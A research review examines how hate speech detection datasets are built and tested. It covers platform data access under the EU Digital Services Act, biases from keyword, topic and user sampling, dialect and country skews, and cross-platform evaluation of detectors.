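The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal claim to data from very large platforms (those with more than 45 million users in the EU). Under Article 40(12), they apply to the company for publicly visible data. Under Article 40(4), they apply through national regulators for internal data, such as records of how a platform flags problematic posts. The Article 40(4) route has been fully open only since October 2025, and according to Bruns's notes from September 2026, regulators had not yet approved any requests.

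Article 40(12) is more useful for building datasets, because most datasets consist of public posts. However, it does not cover every platform in the table. Reddit, Telegram and Bluesky were not designated as very large platforms at the time of NetLab UFRJ's assessment, so the companies themselves decided how open to be.

X was the first company the European Commission penalised under the act. The *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) found that X had broken three of the act's articles, including Article 40(12), and fined it €120 million. Euronews (2025) reported that €40 million of this was for obstructing researchers, €45 million for the misleading blue checkmark and €35 million for defects in the advertising register.

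Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, describe the evidence behind the research part of the fine. For five months after the data access obligation took effect, X had no defined process for assessing researchers' applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It told the Commission about only three employees who handled applications, all part-time. It also turned away researchers based outside the EU and pointed rejected applicants to its paid plans.

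The Commission rejected these practices and decided that a platform cannot refuse researchers merely because they work outside the EU or do not belong to an institution. The research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, which include illegal content and threats to fundamental rights, but it may examine what users post as well as how the platform works. It may also include posts from outside the EU if they improve the study. On this reading, a comparison of hate against migrants in Germany and the United States could qualify.

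It is less clear whether researchers may publish the resulting dataset. Article 40(12) allows them to use the data "solely" for research on such risks, and Marsh and Seiling note that the decision leaves open how far this restricts what researchers produce from the data. A team could run into this restriction if it let anyone, including companies that sell moderation software, download the posts it collected.

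On 15 July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to correct the breaches. X will give eligible researchers free access, screen applications faster, and stop contractually banning these researchers from scraping public data (collecting it automatically from web pages), according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission accepted it after clarifying several points that X must consider. X's appeal against the fine continues, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026).

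Bekavac and Palmieri see two gaps in the plan. X promises "appropriate volumes of data" without saying how much that is, and it could still block scrapers by technical means even though its contract no longer forbids them. Recent attempts to get data from X also give some reason for caution. NetLab UFRJ applied under the DSA in October 2025 and received a final rejection in December without further justification. Democracy Reporting International and a German civil rights organisation sued X for data, in what EU DisinfoLab describes as one of the first private enforcement actions under the act.

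Other companies have been slow to give researchers random samples of posts. Science Feedback requested them under Article 40(12) for *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), a study of misinformation on several platforms, but only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube offered API access instead, and the team had to do extra work to make the results comparable. This matters for hate speech research because researchers can estimate prevalence from a random sample, but not from posts found by keyword search.

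### The UK taskforce

Researchers in the UK have no comparable right, though the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives the government powers to create one. Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded data programme, set up an independent taskforce to advise on access. The programme's *Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce* lists over-reliance on specific platforms among the problems the group was meant to address.

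The taskforce published its final report on 9 September 2026. According to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026), the group recommends clearer legal guidance on scraping in the public interest, common standards for data donation (in which users give researchers their own data), and an independent intermediary set up by law. The intermediary could accredit researchers and manage secure access, so researchers would not have to negotiate with each platform separately. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026), who led the writing of the report, expects these routes to develop at different speeds, since regulators could issue guidance on scraping soon but the intermediary still needs decisions on its funding, governance and technical design. These are still only recommendations, so a UK team planning a study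 this year has to work with the access shown in the table.

### Why old tweets stay in use

A researcher who cannot afford new tweets can still use old ones, but how well this works depends on how the first team shared them. Twitter restricted bulk sharing of tweet text but let academics publish post identifiers, the numbers it assigns to individual posts. A second team could send these numbers to the API and download the text. Waseem and Hovy released their 16,914 labelled tweets as identifiers.

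Sharing identifiers respects users' decisions to delete their tweets, because deleted tweets can't be downloaded later. But the dataset shrinks, and probably not at random, since platforms remove posts that break their rules and suspend the people who write them. If a hypothetical dataset has 1,000 hateful and 9,000 harmless tweets, and 40% of the hateful and 10% of the harmless ones disappear, a later team will download 600 hateful and 8,100 harmless tweets. The hateful share falls from 10% to 6.9%, and the most extreme examples may disappear first. Two detectors reported as using the same dataset may therefore have learned from different posts.

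Bekavac and Palmieri's work on TikTok suggests how fast such losses can be. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because they had violated the platform's terms, and the rate was about twice as high for political content. Those figures do not apply directly to old tweets, but they show that a delay of weeks can matter. Deletion is a bigger problem here than cost, because deleted tweets cannot be recovered at any price, while downloading everything that remains of the Waseem and Hovy dataset would cost at most $85 at half a cent per tweet.

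Datasets shared as full text, such as Davidson's, do not shrink when the original posts are deleted, and researchers have strong reasons to keep using them. A team that proposes a new detector needs to show that it beats earlier ones on the same test posts. A new Telegram dataset might be closer to the team's problem, but no one has published scores on it yet. The team would also have to pay for labels, while Davidson's dataset includes three judgements on each of its 24,783 tweets, more than 74,000 in total, for free.

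Shared tasks, competitions in which organisers rank detectors on posts whose labels they withhold, strengthen this effect. Many entrants publish papers based on the same data, so the organisers' choice of platform can determine the platform for dozens of papers. The data then become a benchmark that later researchers use to compare detectors. When organisers choose YouTube comments, research concentrates on YouTube instead, as seems to have happened with Tamil.

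There is little evidence on whether researchers have left Twitter since 2023. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* reports that work on social networks has "slowly started to shift" elsewhere, but it gives no figures and concerns fake accounts rather than hate speech. Most of the studies it reviews date from 2024 or earlier and probably used data collected before the price rise. Clausen and colleagues, whose search ran until September 2025, found a steep rise in publications from 2023 to 2024, just after free access ended, but they do not report platforms by year, so their results don't show whether researchers left Twitter.

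The evidence that old tweets remain in use is clearer. Edman and colleagues, for instance, trained their 2026 detector partly on Davidson's 2017 dataset. Such reuse can keep Twitter dominant in published results for years after researchers stop collecting new tweets. Access rules are more likely to affect where new datasets come from. If they do, more datasets will come from YouTube, Telegram and Bluesky, which are free to anyone with an account, and Facebook will remain under-represented even though its audience is much larger than X's.

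## Selecting posts within a platform, and whose posts that leaves out

Researchers with access to a platform still have to choose which posts people will label. A random sample would give every post the same chance of selection, but researchers rarely use one. Wiegand and colleagues examined six frequently cited datasets of abusive language and found that none was a purely random sample.

### The cost of a random sample

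The main obstacle to random sampling is that hate is rare. Founta and colleagues, who built a large Twitter dataset in 2018, estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. Labelling is also expensive. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), Rahman, Murthy and colleagues report paying about $5,000 to have three people label each of 9,667 tweets, or roughly 52 cents a tweet. At that price, if 1% of tweets are hateful, finding 1,000 hateful ones in a random sample means labelling 100,000 tweets for about $52,000. If 14% of the candidates are hateful, as in the dataset Rahman's team built, it means labelling about 7,100 tweets for under $4,000.

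Researchers therefore look for hate where they expect to find it. Wang and colleagues counted how the makers of 135 datasets did this.

| Method | What researchers collect | Datasets | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Posts with chosen words or hashtags | 73 (54%) | Hate in other words or spellings |
| Pages | Posts sent to accounts, pages or forums that attract hate | 26 (19%) | Hate against less prominent targets |
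| Users | Posts by accounts known for hate | 25 (19%) | Hate from people who post it occasionally |
| Model scores | Posts that an existing detector scores as likely hateful | 7 (5%) | Hate that the detector does not recognise |

Researchers combined several selection methods in 47 datasets (35%). Requiring a post to contain a keyword and also come from a listed account makes the sample narrower than either method alone would, while accepting posts that meet either condition makes it broader. A dataset's documentation therefore needs to state how the methods were combined as well as which ones were used.

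### Lists of slurs and lists of topics

Keyword sampling collects posts that contain slurs, such as those on the Hatebase list used for the Davidson dataset, or terms for subjects that tend to provoke abuse. To measure how much of the hate that slur lists miss is in a dataset, Rahman's team divided the number of hateful posts without a listed word by the number with one. This ratio, which they call relative coverage, is zero for any dataset that consists only of posts with listed words. It was 10.4% for Founta's dataset, which mixes random and keyword sampling, and 14.6% for their own, which they built without keywords. About one hateful tweet in eight in their dataset therefore contained no listed word. The share on Twitter as a whole may well be higher, because the models they used to select tweets for labeling were trained mostly on keyword datasets.

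Rahman and colleagues then trained three detectors on most of their dataset and tested them on the rest. The best, based on BERT, found 65 of the 119 hateful tweets that contained a listed word but only 4 of the 15 that did not. The other two detectors found one and two of those 15. One more detection among the 15 would raise recall by almost seven percentage points, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but all three detectors missed a larger share of the hateful tweets without a listed word.

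Searching for posts by topic can find hate speech that contains no slurs, but it ties the hate speech collected to a few subjects. Waseem and Hovy's 17 search terms, for example, included the hashtag WomenAgainstFeminism. The six-dataset comparison shows how this affected their data.

### What a detector learns from a topic list

Wiegand and colleagues merged each dataset's labels into "abuse" and "no abuse", then trained and tested the same type of classifier on each dataset. As a rough measure of explicit abuse, they also counted how many abusive posts contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words. In the table, "enriched random" means a random sample to which the dataset's creators added likely abuse, such as comments by users Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks.

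| Dataset | Source | Selection | Abusive posts | Of these, with an abusive word | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | Enriched random | 9.6% | 76.9% | 0.88 |
| Founta | Twitter | Enriched random | 14.1% | 75.9% | 0.87 |
| Razavi | Various | Enriched random | 31.9% | 64.7% | 0.83 |
| Warner | Various | By topic | 14.3% | 51.3% | 0.72 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Twitter | By topic | 35.3% | 44.4% | 0.80 |
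| Kumar | Facebook | By topic | 58.1% | 32.7% | 0.70 |

Abuse without abusive words should be harder to detect, and the classifier's scores mostly fall as abusive words become rarer. The exception is the Waseem and Hovy dataset, on which the classifier scored 0.80 even though fewer than half of the abusive tweets contain an abusive word.

To find out why, the team ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word appears in abusive posts with how often it would if word and label were unrelated:

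PMI(word, abuse) = log [ *P*(word, abuse) / (*P*(word) × *P*(abuse)) ]

In Founta's dataset, the top ten words were nearly all insults and swear words. In Waseem and Hovy's, they included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because many of the tweets discuss whether women should commentate on football. Both datasets come from Twitter, so the platform cannot explain the difference. The other topic-based datasets had similar problems. In Warner's, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts, and in Kumar's, ordinary Arabic names such as Nahid were strongly associated with abuse.

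The team then applied the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data to 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were. This means at most 25 of the 350 flagged tweets were abusive, a precision of no more than about 7%.

In another experiment, the researchers deleted words from the dataset before training and testing. Deleting 25 topic words that they judged unrelated to abuse lowered macro-F1 from 0.80 to 0.75, and deleting the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 0.76. Each deletion removed only about 0.2% of the vocabulary. The 25 words came from the 100 most strongly associated with abuse, so topic words further down the list probably still helped the classifier, and the full effect of topic is likely larger.

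### Selection or source?

Most of the six datasets differ in source as well as selection, so the table alone cannot show which of the two lowers the scores. In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) repeated the comparison within single sources. They drew random samples of 20,000 posts from each of two large collections, Wikipedia discussions and Civil Comments, and samples of the same size from posts containing topic words such as "immigration" or "feminism".

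| Collection | Selection | Abusive posts | F1, abusive class | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Random | 9.5% | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Wikipedia | By topic | 6.2% | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Civil Comments | Random | 8.1% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Civil Comments | By topic | 9.3% | 0.29 | 0.62 |

(The macro-F1 column averages their scores for the two classes.) Topic sampling made abuse harder to detect in both collections, as Wiegand's team had found, but scores differed more between the collections than between the sampling methods. Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling strategy. They put the effect of selection at about 1%, which is too low, since F1 for the abusive class fell by 14 points on Wikipedia and by 5 on Civil Comments.

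Their "source" effect also includes differences in labelling, because the two collections used different labelling schemes. Searching for topic words in an existing broad collection is also a milder intervention than building a dataset from a few search terms. When they narrowed the topic to posts that mention "Trump", the abusive share of the Civil Comments sample rose to 13.6% and F1 for the abusive class rose to 0.39, so even the choice of topic changed the result. The experiment is good evidence that source and selection both matter, but it does not show how much of the source effect is due to the platform.

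### A few authors in the Waseem and Hovy data

Authorship in the Waseem and Hovy dataset is even more concentrated within each class of hateful tweets. Wiegand's team found that two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets and that a single account wrote 99% of the racist ones. That account posted 1,915 racist tweets, and the next most prolific posted eight. Two teams had reported better detection after giving their models information about authors, but they had tested the idea only on this dataset, where so few accounts wrote the hateful tweets that it was almost bound to work.

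Arango and colleagues tested the effect of limiting each user to at most 250 hateful tweets, in a study reviewed in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022). Wiegand's team had not tested any such limit, but by their counts, this one removes about 3,500 tweets by the three most prolific accounts, more than half of the hateful tweets in the dataset. Arango's team made up for the loss with hateful tweets from the Davidson dataset, and the resulting detector did substantially better on a Twitter dataset it had not been trained on.

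That result supports the cap but does not isolate its effect, because the added tweets also brought new topics and vocabulary. Garg and colleagues point out that the training and test data may simply have shared more topics afterwards. A cleaner test would compare the capped dataset with an uncapped one of the same size that included the same added tweets.

### Pages that attract hate and accounts that produce it

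Researchers who collect replies to a likely target do not have to guess which words attackers will use. The datasets that Tonneau and colleagues list include 6,550 Arabic tweets sent to well-known female journalists in Lebanon in October 2019 and 7,000 Instagram comments on posts by major Brazilian politicians. Such collections can capture insults that no word list contains, but they show how people attack public figures. Abuse of a private individual may look different, as may conversations about a minority among people who all dislike that minority.

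Researchers who choose users first and then collect their posts find hate efficiently, but they risk drawing much of it from a few people, as in the Waseem and Hovy data. The choice of communities also adds a political skew. Vidgen and Derczynski report that researchers have sampled far-right communities more than far-left ones, and they warn that detectors may learn right-wing styles of speech along with the general features of hate. Someone who used such a detector to compare hate on the left and the right could underestimate it on the left.

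### Letting models choose the candidates

Using a model to pick candidates avoids the need for a word list but introduces the model's own biases. For a shared task, Mandl, Modha and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020*, began with a public archive of tweets unfiltered by keyword. They trained a deliberately weak classifier on older datasets, kept the tweets it flagged and added a random 5% of the rest. The classifier flagged about 2,600 of roughly 35,000 English tweets.

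Of the 1,856 English training tweets that the labellers marked as hateful, offensive or profane, 1,377 (74%) were merely profane and 158 (9%) were hate speech. Of the Hindi training tweets marked this way, 17% were merely profane and 28% were hate speech. One reason may be that the organisers had trained the Hindi classifier on partly different data, but the languages and labellers also differed. The random 5% is a useful safeguard because researchers cannot tell what the classifier missed unless they have posts it did not flag.

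Rahman's team used pooling, a technique from search engine research, to reduce dependence on any single model. They trained five types of model on each of five earlier datasets, then applied the 25 resulting models to a large random sample of tweets. Any tweet that at least one model scored above a threshold entered the pool, and people labelled a random selection from it. The team set the threshold below the top scores because the highest-ranked tweets were too alike. In the resulting dataset, 14.1% of tweets were hateful, compared with 5.8% in the Davidson dataset. The tweets also came from a wide range of users, with only seven of the 9,534 contributing more than two.

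Pooling still misses hate that all the models score low, and these models had similar gaps because all five training datasets came from Twitter and at least four came from keyword searches. The team therefore also tested active learning, which needs only a few labelled examples to start. In each round, a model picks the posts it scores as most likely to be hateful, people label them, and the model learns from the new labels. This found about 80% of the hateful tweets with half the labelling effort. But the team ran the test only on tweets already in the pool, so it doesn't show whether active learning finds hate that pooling misses.

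### Tweets in African American English

Selection can also affect how a detector treats people who are not posting hate. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a detector on each of five Twitter datasets and compared how often each detector flagged tweets in African American English and in Standard American English.

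For the comparison, Davidson's team used 59.2 million tweets with US locations, which earlier researchers had matched with census data on the neighbourhoods they came from. The earlier researchers had used these tweets to build a language model that estimates how closely a tweet's wording resembles that of each of four ethnic groups. Davidson's team kept users whose tweets averaged at least 80% on the model's Black or white component, which left 1.1 million "black-aligned" and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and averaged the share of tweets that each detector put in each class.

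They then repeated the test on tweets containing the "-a" form of the n-word, which many African Americans use casually, and on tweets containing "bitch". If the detectors flagged black-aligned tweets more often only because such words are more common in them, the gap should disappear among tweets that all contain the same word. The last three columns show the black-aligned rate divided by the white-aligned rate.

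| Training dataset and label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio, all tweets | Ratio, with n-word | Ratio, with "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Waseem: sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Davidson: hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Davidson: offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Golbeck: harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
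| Founta: hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Founta: abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Across all tweets, racism in the Waseem and Hovy data was the only label that a detector gave significantly less often to black-aligned tweets, and both rates were below 0.5%. Among tweets containing a given word, most gaps shrank, some disappeared and one grew.

The published figures imply that tweets containing the n-word account for about 40% of the gap in hate labels between black-aligned and white-aligned tweets for the detector trained on the Davidson dataset. The word appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and the detector labelled 57.8% and 64.5% of these, respectively, as hate. These tweets therefore contribute 1.3 percentage points (0.0225 × 0.578) to the black-aligned rate and 0.1 points to the white-aligned rate, which explains 1.2 of the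 3.0 points between the groups. Without them, the black-aligned rate would still be about twice the white-aligned rate. For the "offensive" label, the two words together explain at most a fifth of the gap.

Other words probably explain part of the remainder. Nobody had labelled the comparison tweets for abuse, so the study also cannot show how many of the flags were wrong. Davidson and colleagues expected white-aligned tweets to contain more racist language, if anything, so a real difference in hate is unlikely to explain the gap in that label. This argument is weaker for "offensive", because that label depends heavily on who is speaking and to whom.

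The five training datasets and the test tweets all come from Twitter, so a change of platform cannot have caused the gap. Selection probably contributed. Hatebase contains thousands of terms, but people on Twitter used some terms common in African American English far more than the rest, so the search returned a disproportionate number of tweets in that dialect. Labelling is the other likely cause. Garg and colleagues describe a later experiment that supports this, in which Sap and colleagues (2019) found that labellers were more likely to call a tweet harmless when told its dialect or the author's likely race.

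Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the labels by having GPT-3 rewrite black-aligned tweets in white-aligned English and marking the original as harmless if the rewritten version counted as harmless. A detector trained on the corrected data wrongly flagged fewer black-aligned tweets. Huang and colleagues, however, inferred race from Twitter profiles instead of wording and found that both words from Davidson's second test were more closely associated with white authors. The 2019 gaps are therefore best read as differences between ways of writing. They do not measure how often a detector would flag Black users, many of whom do not tweet mainly in African American English.

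### Countries

A dataset in a widely spoken language can leave out most of the countries where that language is used. Tonneau and colleagues investigated this for English, Arabic and Spanish by locating the users whose tweets appear in hate speech datasets. They obtained tweet identifiers for 19 of the 32 Twitter datasets in these languages and requested location data from Twitter. If a tweet had a geotag, they assigned the user to that country. Otherwise, they used a Google tool to convert the location in the user's profile to a country, which was right in 92–96% of the cases they checked.

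| Language | Tweets located | Share of all posts in the language's datasets | Countries that dominate | Correlation with Twitter users by country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50,116 | 8% | US and UK | 0.99 |
| Arabic | 247,408 | 52% | Jordan | 0.21 |
| Spanish | 13,273 | 27% | Chile and Spain | 0.43 |

In each language, the countries named in the table accounted for most of the authors the team could locate, far exceeding their share of the language's speakers or of its Facebook and Instagram users. India, Nigeria and Pakistan were under-represented in English; Egypt, Algeria and Iraq in Arabic; and Colombia, Venezuela and Peru in Spanish. The English result is the least reliable, because the team could locate so few of the posts, and users in some countries may be more willing than others to give a location.

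A country's over-representation has two parts, which multiply:

dataset share / speaker share = (Twitter share / speaker share) × (dataset share / Twitter share)

The first factor on the right comes from who uses Twitter, and the second from how researchers chose tweets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10% of a language's speakers, 30% of its Twitter users and 60% of the tweet authors in its datasets. The datasets then over-represent the country by a factor of six, which is a factor of three from Twitter use multiplied by a factor of two from tweet selection.

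For Arabic, selection matters most. One dataset, which sampled users in Jordan's main cities, contains 403,688 of the survey's 478,326 Arabic posts, or 84%. Chile is prominent in the Spanish data because one team searched for Chilean slang to study hate in Chile. Each dataset suits its own purpose, but treating the combined data as representative of Arabic or Spanish in general introduces bias.

The correlation of 0.99 for English suggests that Twitter's user base explains most of the pattern, but selection could still have a large effect. If five countries had 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10% of Twitter's users but 65, 20, 5, 5 and 5% of the authors in datasets, the correlation would be 1, even though selection had halved the share of three of them. Tonneau and colleagues found large gaps between the English datasets and Twitter's users, and they suspect that the makers did not intend them, since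 hardly any mention a country.

Labellers who come from a different place than a post's author can also introduce errors. "Paki" is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in Britain, so the correct label depends on where the author is, and a labeller who doesn't know the local meaning may choose the wrong one. About two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets report where both the posts and the labellers come from, and the two at least partly match. None of the English datasets reports both.

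## Testing a detector on platforms it was not trained on

A cross-platform test measures how well a detector works on posts from a platform it was not trained on. The researcher trains it on posts from platform A, scores it on held-out posts from A and on posts from B, and reports the difference. Repeating this for every pair of platforms gives a grid of scores. Each pair needs a test in both directions because the results can differ. In one 2018 experiment that Yin and Zubiaga review, detectors trained on the Davidson dataset and tested on the Waseem dataset did better than those trained on Waseem and tested on Davidson.

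### What the difference in scores measures

The difference can mislead if platform B is simply harder. If *S*(A→B) is the score of a detector trained on A and tested on B, there are two possible comparisons:

drop = *S*(A→A) − *S*(A→B)

gap = *S*(B→B) − *S*(A→B)

Suppose a detector trained on tweets scores 0.80 on tweets and 0.60 on YouTube comments, a drop of 20 points. If a detector trained on YouTube comments scores only 0.65 on them, most of the drop comes from the comments being harder to classify. Training on YouTube comments instead of tweets would add about 5 points, and this gap is a better measure of the harm from a Twitter-only dataset than the 20-point drop. The drop is still useful to someone who already has the detector and wants to know how much worse it will do on YouTube.

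The share of hateful posts in each test set also affects the result. Suppose a detector finds 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones on both platforms. If 50% of the test posts are hateful on one platform and 10% on the other, F1 for the hateful class is 0.84 on the first and 0.59 on the second, although the detector works equally well on both. AUC does not change with the share of hateful posts, because it depends only on how the detector ranks them against harmless ones. The share can differ widely even within one platform. In *Hate Speech Detection Using Cross-Platform Social Media Data In English and German* (2024), labellers applied the same definition to YouTube comments and marked 37.4% of the English ones and 4.6% of the German ones as hateful.

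We have good reason to expect the platform itself to affect how well a detector works. Vidgen and Derczynski pointed to differences in post length, users, norms and moderation, and vocabulary varies with all of these. Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2026), in *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, add that platforms differ in which groups users attack and how openly. But datasets from different platforms usually also differ in search terms, definitions, labellers and the share of hateful posts. Three kinds of test separate the platform's effect from these other differences to different degrees.

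| Test | What changes | What a loss can show |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets from different platforms, each with its own labels | Platform, selection and labels | That the detector transfers badly, but not why |
| Different datasets from one platform | Selection and labels | How large a loss can be without a change of platform |
| Posts from several platforms under one labelling scheme | Platform, and selection if it differs | The platform effect, if selection is also alike |

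### Early tests between datasets

Most early tests were of the first two kinds. Karan and Šnajder (2018) trained linear classifiers on datasets of tweets, Facebook posts, Wikipedia discussions and news comments, and found that the classifiers scored lower on datasets they had not been trained on. Swamy and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on four datasets and measured drops of 2 to 30 points in macro-F1.

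Arango and colleagues took two detectors with some of the best published results on the Waseem and Hovy dataset and tested them on Basile's dataset. Macro-F1 fell by about 30 points. They also found mistakes that had inflated the original scores. One team had extracted features from the training and test tweets together. The other had duplicated tweets from the smaller class before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both the training and test sets.

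Every dataset in the Swamy and Arango experiments comes from Twitter, so a change of platform cannot explain their losses. Detectors can also transfer fairly well between platforms. When Wiegand's team trained a classifier on the Kaggle, Founta or Razavi dataset, it reached an F1 above 0.70 on the other two. Pairs that included any other dataset reached about 0.60 or less. Kaggle's posts come from Wikipedia, Founta's from Twitter and Razavi's partly from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The makers of all three datasets started from random samples, and most of the abusive posts in them contain an abusive word.

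Comparing the labelled classes supports the same conclusion. Fortuna and colleagues (2020) averaged word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers, over all the posts in each class. The "hate speech" class in the Davidson data was relatively close to "identity hate" on Wikipedia but very different from the racism and sexism classes in the Waseem data, although the Davidson and Waseem datasets both consist of tweets.

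Salminen and colleagues (2020, cited in Shahi and Majchrzak) objected to single-platform research because its detectors may not work on other platforms. Early tests support this objection, though detectors sometimes also performed worse when the platform was not new.

### A 36-point loss between two sets of tweets

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, tried to separate the causes of such a loss. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, a dataset of English posts labelled as offensive or not, and then tested it on MLMA, a hate speech dataset in English, French and Arabic. Macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID, and on MLMA it was 0.431 for English, 0.366 for French and 0.254 for Arabic. The English test involves no change of language, so the team called the whole drop of 0.364 the "dataset effect". They attributed only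 the further drops, 0.065 for French and 0.177 for Arabic, to language.

This breakdown omits platform because OLID and MLMA both consist of tweets. A detector therefore lost 36 points even though the platform (Twitter) and the language (English) stayed the same. That drop is larger than the losses researchers sometimes attribute to a new platform.

The team mainly blames labelling standards, since OLID concentrates on profanity and direct insults while MLMA includes much indirect discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of labelling from the effect of how tweets were selected, because MLMA's makers found tweets by searching for words about identity groups. The researchers also had to convert one set of labels into the other, and they counted every MLMA tweet as offensive unless its only label was "normal".

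Much of the loss also comes from the test set. By this rule, 88.2% of the English MLMA test tweets are offensive. A program that called every tweet offensive would reach a macro-F1 of 0.47, compared with 0.43 for the trained detector. When the team added half of the MLMA data to the training set, the score on the other half rose only to between 0.51 and 0.54. Training on MLMA data therefore recovered at most 11 of the 36 points lost, at least for this model and these training methods.

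### One labelling scheme, several platforms

Another study by two of the same researchers comes closer to isolating the effect of the platform. Ren, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining*, trained a detector on COLD, a dataset from the microblog Weibo and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. It reached an F1 of 0.79 for the offensive class on COLD's test set. They then tested it on 500 comments from each of four platforms. People had labelled all of these comments under a single scheme as normal, explicitly offensive or implicitly offensive (using sarcasm, metaphor or wordplay without openly abusive words).

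Two of the platforms, Tieba (a discussion forum) and Xiaohongshu (a lifestyle app), were not in COLD. The researchers collected the Weibo and Xiaohongshu comments from trending topics and took the other two sets from ToxiCN, an existing dataset.

| Platform | In training data | Origin of test comments | Offensive | Of these, implicit | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhihu | Yes | ToxiCN | 46% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.56 |
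| Tieba | No | ToxiCN | 50% | 51% | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Weibo | Yes | Trending topics | 33% | 51% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Xiaohongshu | No | Trending topics | 34% | 86% | 0.14 | 0.22 |

On all four platforms, flagging every comment would have given a higher F1, between 0.49 and 0.67, though with far more false alarms.

The detector was trained on Zhihu and Weibo, but it did better on Tieba, which it was not trained on, than on Weibo, so familiarity with the platform does not fully explain the results. Among the ToxiCN comments, it scored only 2 points lower on Tieba than on Zhihu. Among the comments from trending topics, it scored 21 points lower on Xiaohongshu, which was also unfamiliar, than on Weibo, but much more of the offensive content on Xiaohongshu was implicit. That could be a lasting feature of the platform, if its users hide insults to get past moderators, or it could come from the topics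 that happened to be trending.

The team also measured how different each set was from COLD using the proxy A-distance, which depends on how easily a program can learn to tell two collections apart. It is 0 if the program can only guess and 2 if it never makes a mistake. The distance was 0.96 for Zhihu, 1.32 for Tieba, 1.67 for Weibo and 1.69 for Xiaohongshu. The new Weibo comments were almost as unlike COLD as those from Xiaohongshu, a platform that COLD does not include. The researchers suggest that the time of collection, the topics and the way they cleaned the text are likely reasons.

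The four test sets share a labelling scheme, but COLD has its own, so the fall from 0.79 may partly reflect the different labelling standards. To check, the team reviewed 192 comments on which the detector and the labellers disagreed. They judged 59% to be errors by the detector, 22% to be borderline and 18% to be wrong labels, which suggests that bad labels cause a minority of the failures. However, the reviewers presumably applied the test sets' scheme, so a comment that COLD's labellers would have called harmless could count as the detector's error.

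Data for a cleaner test have existed since 2020. For the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, collected 50,070 comments, about 40% from Reddit, 40% from Twitter and 20% from YouTube. More than 11,000 crowd workers in the United States rated the comments on the same ten components of hate speech. A statistical model then combined their ratings into one score per comment:

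log (*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side is the log odds that a labeller chooses rating *k* rather than the one below it. On the right, θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is the difficulty of the component, α is the labeller's general tendency towards high or low ratings, and τₖ is the difficulty of the step up to *k*. The model estimates α separately, so a comment does not get a higher score just because strict labellers rated it.

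The team also used the same selection method on each platform, sorting comments by predicted hatefulness and by whether they seemed to mention an identity group, then sampling from every category. The platform varies while the labelling scheme and the selection method stay the same. The scores had similar distributions on all three platforms, but this does not show that a detector would transfer well. Oversampling the same categories everywhere tends to make the distributions alike, and users of different platforms may express equally hateful views in different words.

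Kennedy's team trained their detector on all three platforms together. To measure the effect of the platform, researchers could instead train one detector per platform and test each on all three, which would produce the nine scores in the grid. The corpus has only about 10,000 YouTube comments, so using 8,000 comments from each platform for training and 2,000 for testing would keep the sizes equal.

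Small differences would still be hard to interpret because each comment has few ratings. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), which draws 1,000 comments from each platform in the corpus, counts 7,082 human votes on whether the 3,000 comments are hate speech. That is an average of 2.4 votes per comment, and the votes are tied for 379 comments. Using the continuous score avoids having to break these ties.

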